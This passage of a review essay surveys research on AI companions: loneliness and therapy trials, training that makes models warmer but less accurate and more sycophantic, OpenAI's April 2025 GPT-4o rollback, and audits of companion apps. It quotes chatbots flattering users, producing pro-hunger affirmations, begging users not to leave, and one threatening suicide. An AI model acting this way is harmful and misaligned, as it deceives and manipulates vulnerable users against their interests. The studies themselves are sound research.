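| Bond, day 27 (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | 35% | 69% |
| Minutes of moderate activity a day, days 22–30 | 41 | 39 |

When saying goodbye, users could choose a plain "Bye" or tell Laura they would miss her. Some companion apps now try to keep people talking when they say goodbye, but Laura did not. Users of the relational version were also more eager to keep working with her, and three pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running. But users of the relational version didn't exercise more than the others. The control group, which had no Laura, also averaged 39 minutes a day.

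The tests behind these results were one-tailed, so they checked for a difference only in the direction the researchers had predicted. A two-tailed test also allows for the opposite, that small talk and jokes put people off. It doubles the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance. For the bond score on day 7, p would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A one-tailed test is reasonable when a result in the other direction wouldn't matter, but here it would have, and one participant said, "I didn't really like Laura very much."

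The bond score for day 27 passes a two-tailed test on the reported figures. But an ordinary t-test on the article's averages and spreads gives a value of about 1.2, not the reported 2.26, so the analysis may have included an adjustment that the article doesn't describe. The difference in goodbyes is large enough to pass both checks.

Bickmore and Picard suggested several reasons why exercise hadn't changed. The study may have been too small or too short, and a stronger bond may not be enough without more agreement on tasks and goals. Many participants were also active already. After the study had begun, the researchers picked out a subgroup of about 45 of the least active participants. In the final week, those with either version of Laura reported more active days than those without her (5.7 against 3.4). If that result is reliable, the daily conversation about goals helped, with or without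 sympathy.

### Feeling heard

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of spending 15 minutes: chatting with Jessie, a friendly chatbot that used a language model instead of menus, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the chatbot or a person. The drop of 3 after YouTube could have been chance, and loneliness rose by 5 after doing nothing. The human partners were strangers recruited through the same website, and each chat group had only about 50 people, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

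In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to Jessie every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points during an average session. A control group of 362 people, who only answered questions about loneliness, also became less lonely over the week. People who had just finished a chat were about 5 points less lonely than the control group. This gap didn't grow from day to day, so Jessie seems to have given people similar relief each time without the benefits building up.

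De Freitas and colleagues then tried to find out why it worked. They had 1,381 people each use one of three chatbots for 15 minutes, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. The first was Jessie. The second was an assistant that would discuss many topics but stayed formal and offered no emotional responses. The third would only do arithmetic, convert units and help with grammar.

| | Jessie | Formal assistant | Limited chatbot |
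|---|---|---|---|
| How far users felt heard (0 to 100) | 71 | 25 | 12 |
| How well it performed, in users' view (0 to 100) | 82 | 69 | 51 |
| Fall in loneliness (points) | 8.7 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for most of Jessie's advantage over the assistant, and for at least twice as much of it as the chatbot's perceived performance. But people rated how heard they felt in the same sitting as their loneliness, so a good mood might have improved both ratings. Jessie also differed from the other two in more than empathy. It had a name, and while it composed a reply the screen showed "Jessie is writing", whereas users of the others saw "Processing your request, please wait." The limited chatbot turned down any attempt at conversation, which could make a lonely person feel worse.

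All three used the same model, so they presumably had the same ability to work out what a user felt. Their instructions determined whether they showed it. Users' sense of being heard still ranged from 12 to 71, so it is a poor guide to how much a system understands.

### What happens when people know it is a machine

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments on artificial empathy. Both outside raters and the people receiving support tend to prefer short empathic messages from AI to those from humans. In one meta-analysis, the advantage was 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But in most of these studies, people didn't know who had written the message and couldn't choose who wrote it, whereas most people who talk to an AI companion know it is an AI. When researchers label a message as AI-generated, people rate it as less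 empathic and find it less satisfying.

*AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) describes research by Amit Goldenberg, a psychologist at Harvard Business School. People and ChatGPT-4 both suggested kinder ways to view an upsetting event, such as a friend forgetting a promised birthday dinner. Participants rated ChatGPT's suggestions as more effective, empathic and original than 80% of the human ones. The advantage shrank when Goldenberg's team revealed which suggestions came from AI. People can therefore find the same sentence more or less empathic depending on who they think wrote it. This fits Anat Perry's view that people value empathy partly for the effort behind it.

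Shi and co-authors, including Goldenberg, asked participants to recall a recent emotional event and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About two-thirds chose the AI, which they expected to be less judgemental. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one or the other, told them which, and had them chat for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

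People who had wanted the AI and got it gave the conversation the best ratings for empathy and enjoyment. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who got a human, but their other ratings were about the same. Shi and colleagues had a language model score how empathic the AI's replies were, and found no difference between replies to people who had wanted the AI and replies to people who hadn't, so the difference in ratings seems to have come from how people took the replies.

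Even so, talking to the AI made people more likely to want to do it again. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose it over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift appeared whether they had first wanted the AI or a person. The human listeners were other participants, and people who had asked for a human got less support than they had expected. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone coped better with the event afterwards.

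People may also prefer an adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some didn't discuss it at all. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. A decision about charity has little to do with loneliness or grief, but the pattern resembles FitTrack's, where people grew fonder of Laura without exercising more.

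### A therapy chatbot with measurable results

The best evidence that a chatbot can help people comes from therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on sample dialogues between therapists and patients. The 210 participants were adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot immediately, with daily reminders for the first four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

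After four weeks, scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Anxiety and eating problems also improved more with Therabot. People used it for an average of about six hours in total. On the kind of inventory that Bickmore and Picard had used for Laura, they rated their working alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

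These are real improvements in people's health, but comparing a treatment with a waiting list makes it look better than it is. Depressed people often volunteer for a trial when they feel at their worst, then improve somewhat without treatment. In this trial, about two-fifths of the fall in depressive symptoms in the Therabot group would probably have happened without it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms, but this doesn't subtract the improvement on the waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of the best cognitive therapy. The trial had no group with a human therapist, so that comparison relies on other studies.

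Therabot also combined several features that might each have helped: it sympathised, taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, reminded people to take part and was available in the middle of the night. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach such techniques and finds short-term improvements in depression throughout, but mixed results for anxiety. In the earliest trial, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information. Woebot largely followed preset rules at the time, so people may benefit from a program that understands little about them.

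Staff supervised Therabot during the trial by Heinz and colleagues. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user mentioning suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice. The trial is evidence for a supervised treatment built with clinicians. It is much weaker evidence for an ordinary companion app, which may have neither Therabot's training nor staff to supervise it.

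### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), led a two-week trial that compared a chatbot with a human texting partner. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-term students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the team registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

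Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a better mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. But only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. They were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

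This is compatible with the results for Jessie, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a chat, while Li's team measured it after two weeks. A pleasant conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing its cause, whereas a fellow student can change the cause, for instance by turning up at lunch. Li also found that students were more likely to return sympathy to a person than to Sam, and suggests that people need to give care as well as receive it. If so, even a chatbot that understood its user perfectly would leave the need to give care unmet. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, added that students have plenty of people around them, and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly adult.

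### Turning the warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured all three outcomes in one trial. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes every weekday to one of five versions of the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers made the versions by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude's "loving" vector. The warmest version joked, expressed emotion and took an interest in the user, as if it wanted a relationship. The coldest was formal and distant.

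People felt better understood by the warm versions, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. They were also sadder when conversations ended and more eager to have an AI companion in future, by about 6 points each. But their emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was no better at the end of the month. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and a trial this large would probably have detected even a small benefit. There was no clear effect on loneliness or social connection either, and people rated the warm versions as no more helpful.

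The appeal of warmth also faded. People found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points in the first session, but by only 4 in the twentieth. Moderately warm versions did better than the warmest one, which some people may have found excessive.

The five versions ran on one model and differed in manner, not in what they knew about the user, yet people felt better understood by the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues also let some of the chatbots use earlier conversations. Participants easily noticed the memory, but it had no effect on their health. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, warm chatbots seemed more personalised, by 13 points.

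The trial compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a month-long trial of ChatGPT, has the same limitation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used software to block access.

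Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The group's mood and general well-being didn't change measurably. The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. Most used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result is weak evidence about companions, but it suggests that a machine can displace human contact without being emotionally responsive.

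An AI companion can be pleasant to talk to and still leave its user worse off in other relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults, some of whom discussed questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, with a chatbot that flattered them, challenged them or did neither. The flattering chatbot made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding.

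### Understanding, attention and kind words

Someone who feels better after talking to a companion may have benefited from its understanding, from fifteen minutes of apparent attention, or from kind words that would suit almost anyone. The experiments only partly separate these explanations. Klein and colleagues controlled for attention and friendliness, but their program repeated what the user had just told it. Laura's relational behaviour combined small talk, humour, memory and sympathy, and it is unclear which of these made people fond of her.

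Developers of therapy chatbots have begun to compare more similar products. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) describes a double-blind trial in which 160 people used either a rules-based Woebot or a generative AI version of it. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that had no chatbot. These designs can show whether generative AI or a therapeutic method adds anything, but they can't isolate the effect of emotional understanding, because a generative model is also more fluent and varied than a set of rules, and a therapy chatbot gives different advice from ChatGPT.

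Clifford Nass and colleagues came closer in 2005 with a driving study that Picard's slides list as a reference. They made people happy or upset, then put them in a driving simulator with a car voice that sounded either energetic or subdued. Happy drivers had fewer accidents with the energetic voice and upset drivers had fewer with the subdued one, so the benefit came from matching the voice to the driver's mood. But the experimenters already knew each driver's mood, so the car didn't have to detect it.

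A similar experiment with companions would give two groups equally warm and attentive chatbots, but only one chatbot would respond to what the user actually felt. If a woman was nervous about a job interview, one would sympathise with her nerves, while the other would sympathise just as kindly with her frustration at having to wait. If both groups were doing equally well a month later, accurate understanding would have added little. The researchers would have to ask users what they felt, since even the best models in AttuneBench often failed to name what people felt. They would also have to exclude anyone in danger, because deliberately misreading a suicidal person would be indefensible.

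## Warmth, agreement and accuracy: experiments on how models are trained

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made their chatbots warmer by adjusting the model's internal activity. Developers more often add warmth through training, which can also change what a model tells people. The main worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less truthful or works against the user's interests.

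### How a model learns to sound warm

One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of the replies they want. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, but keep every fact unchanged. In principle, training on these replies should change only a model's manner.

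Developers can also reward replies that people like. People compare pairs of replies or click a thumbs-up, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people like being agreed with, this rewards agreement as well as warmth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when that makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability is proportional to

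old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, training with β = 1 raises that to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If correcting the user earned more, the same training would make the model more truthful. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7% with β = 1, so it helps if the model is confident of the facts beforehand.

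In experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found that agreement received higher rewards than correction. They propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy rising above its starting level.

But most sycophancy may come from earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The two papers are compatible, because rewards can only amplify a tendency a model already has. The effect also depends on whose preferences a developer uses, so a company that rewards its own users' thumbs-ups may get a different result.

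### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models, ranging in size from Llama-8b to Llama-70b, on 3,667 rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the models sounded warmer. The original and warm versions then answered questions from four tests covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions as questions about a relative to make them more realistic.

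The warm models made more errors on every test. Error rates rose on average by 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge, 5.4 for conspiracy theories, 8.4 for common falsehoods and 8.6 for medicine. These increases are substantial, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, but all four averages are lower than that. The study's project page gives the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models say that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

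The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a wrong answer that the user believed.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the comparison behind the last row, the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly, but sadness widened it by 60%. Sad users are likely to message AI companions, although Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare.

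### Is the warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well in general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models' replies were shorter, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

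*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that the *Nature* study lacked. The researchers trained three small models on ChatGPT conversations without changing the tone, and these models lost about as much accuracy as models trained on warm versions, or more. On common falsehoods, for example, Llama lost 9 points either way. On general knowledge, a DeepSeek model lost 14 points with the original replies and 5 with warm ones. The researchers attribute the losses to the mismatch between long conversations in the training data and single questions in the tests.

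Both results may be right. The cold control used larger models, which may withstand fine-tuning better, and Llama-8b was the only warm model whose general knowledge clearly suffered. Training on short, direct replies may also help a model answer factual questions, which would make the warm models look worse. However, GPT-4o and Qwen-32b stayed close to their original accuracy after cold training but not after warm training, so warmth is still the more likely cause of the lost accuracy in larger models. Training a large model on unaltered replies would be a better test.

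Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also found ways to reduce the damage. They built a smaller training set that resembled the test tasks, and made one version in which every reply was warm. With this version, scores fell by at most 3 points on the tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods and medical knowledge. However, they fell by between 9 and 23 points on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. In another version, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With this version, the honesty score rose by 20 points in one model and fell by 6 and 8 in the other two. These models were less consistently empathetic than the uniformly warm ones.

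None of this came close to eliminating sycophancy. In the best case, Llama avoided echoing the user's opinion 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. In a preliminary experiment, directly rewarding empathy made a model more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) suggests one reason why warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. Their patterns of activity inside a model overlap. Even after the researchers mathematically removed the overlap, pushing the model away from sycophancy also made it less warm.

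### What agreement does to people

Many questions people ask a companion have no agreed correct answer, such as whether they were right to walk out of a sister's wedding. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, took the user's side. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

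Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply, which took their side, or one that told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

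One of the experiments varied warmth and agreement separately. Participants read replies that were either friendly and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and that either agreed or disagreed. Agreement affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but tone had no significant effect on either. A companion can therefore be warm without distorting its user's judgement, as long as training it for warmth doesn't also make it agree more often.

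These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the difference may have arisen because criticism made participants more apologetic, rather than because flattery made them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a neutral chatbot and gave its chatbots the same instructions about tone. In an additional study with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The harm to judgement may therefore be smaller than Cheng and colleagues reported.

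In the same paper's trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but spent about as much time with others. They also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best.

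### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that picks the model users prefer may therefore pick the more sycophantic one. This seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

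Users soon noticed the model's flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that it was calling people brilliant, visionary and even divine. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it provided them.

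OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. It scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

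Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to hold back models with behavioural problems even if users liked them in trials, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early, and to offer a choice of personalities.

The episode is limited as evidence because the explanation comes from OpenAI itself, there was no control group, and several things changed at once. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Still, a leading developer's tests, including trials with real users, missed a fault that became clear within days of release.

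### Caring words and what the user needs

Sycophancy is hard to test for because a kind reply and a sycophantic one can look alike. *FIGS* (2026) compares 50 pairs of replies that open with the same warm sentence and use the same reasoning but reach opposite conclusions. In one case, a parent asks whether it was wrong to stop grandparents who had refused flu jabs from holding the baby. The emotional validation score in ELEPHANT, a widely used test of sycophancy, flagged both replies in such pairs. A developer who trained a model to do well on that score might make it colder without making it more honest. Yang and colleagues used ELEPHANT as one of their three tests, so some of the sycophancy they measured may have been ordinary kindness.

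*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same words can be appropriate in one context and sycophantic in another. Clinicians interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) thought timing matters a lot. One said validation can be necessary, but others warned that a system that "just keeps agreeing" doesn't help the client move forward, and that it should introduce some challenge later. To time this well, a companion has to understand more than the client's mood.

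Sensitivity to emotion won't make a companion safer if its training has also made it more agreeable. Suppose a woman writes that she feels hopeless and has stopped taking her heart tablets because she thinks they are poisoning her. A sycophantic companion might praise her for listening to her body. A safer one would take her fear seriously, tell her that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and urge her to ring her doctor today. Both would have recognised that she was upset. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the warm models gave worse answers when users were sad.

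A system can also offer comfort or protection in place of the help a user needs. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 models for a similar fault. In its example, a user who has lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A warm reply might advise taking time to process the news but not mention applying for unemployment benefit. Human raters scored replies by ignoring every purely supportive sentence and checking whether useful advice remained.

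GPT-4o failed in 17% of the difficult cases and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 32%. Of the newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 0.8% of cases. Some models made the opposite mistake, offering solutions to people who only wanted sympathy. DeepSeek-V3 did this 23% of the time, and the three newer models did it between 6% and 9% of the time. In one open model, rewarding preferred replies cut failures on problems that combined distress with a practical obstacle from 52% to 14%.

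These results are good evidence that a model can be warm and still give practical help, but a helpful reply can also be sycophantic. In a smaller test with eight models, raters judged 28 of 80 replies sycophantic, and 25 of those gave the user substantial help. Ariel and Laban also didn't check whether the advice was correct. It is unclear how much accuracy the newest models would lose if developers trained them to be warmer, because the *Nature* experiment used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained only small models.

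## Emotional manipulation: audits of companion apps and experiments on users

AI companions can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. They can also play on users' feelings to get them to act against their wishes. In the best-studied case, a user says goodbye and the companion tries to keep them talking.

### Where persuasion ends

Suppose a woman tells her companion app at midnight that she is going to bed, and it replies that she hasn't set an alarm for her morning flight. This is persuasion, because it gives her a reason to stay for another minute and she can judge whether the reason is good. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The paper distinguishes the harm in the process, which exists even if the attempt fails, from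 the harm in the outcome, which arises only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If the companion replies, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," the woman may think this is an afterthought and not realise it is there to keep her online.

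A competing account defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Nothing about this is hidden. A companion that begs the woman to stay is manipulating her in the same way, by making it unpleasant to leave. The hidden-influence account doesn't easily explain why begging is manipulative, because she can see exactly what the companion is trying to get her to do. But the "one more thing" is harder to explain as pressure, since it needn't make anyone uncomfortable.

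Some philosophers hold that either trickery or pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative. This is the most practical view for companions, since apps use both. Goodbyes are a convenient test case because the user has just said they want to leave. Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner. It is hard to think of a similar justification for a companion app's messages begging a user not to go to bed.

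### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with a wellness companion called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from the week-long loneliness experiment with Jessie. Across the three sets combined, the figure is about 13% of conversations. The paper's later statement that nearly a quarter of users sign off this way is true only of Cleverbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in more than half of some of the longest, so an app that responds to them reaches many of its most engaged users.

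The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then send a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app, starting a new account or conversation each time. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and identified six manipulative tactics. Most of the examples below appear in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

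| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
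| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Manipulative tactics appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

The researchers found 374 manipulative replies, which is 37.4% of the 1,000 from the five apps other than Flourish, or 31.2% of all 1,200. But the paper's abstract gives 43%, and its closing discussion says "nearly half". The 43% may come from leaving out Chai as well as Flourish, which would give 347 out of 800, or 43.4%, but the paper doesn't say so. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement for a talk by De Freitas, says "over one-third", which fits the 37.4% figure.

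The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although GPT-4o played the user. The replies came from real commercial apps, but the simulated conversations may have affected them. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions and keep the chat engaging, and "You're leaving already?" is a fairly natural response to a sudden exit after four lively exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative language in conversations with simulated people than in those with real people.

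Role-play also makes the count harder to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Some users may want a jealous vampire who grabs their arm, but the researchers would count that behavior as manipulation.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* draws on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in lasting romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship to escalate. Some initiated unwanted sexual interactions, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that the pressure can go well beyond clingy farewell messages.

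### What the tactics do to people

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative lines. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

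| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

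All five lines kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, while Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) says up to sixteen times as many messages. Both figures describe the same result, because people sent an average of 3.60 messages after the most effective line and 0.23 after an ordinary goodbye, which is 15.7 times as many, or an increase of 14.7 times. The multiple is large mainly because people sent almost nothing after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective line produced three or four extra messages and 82 extra seconds.

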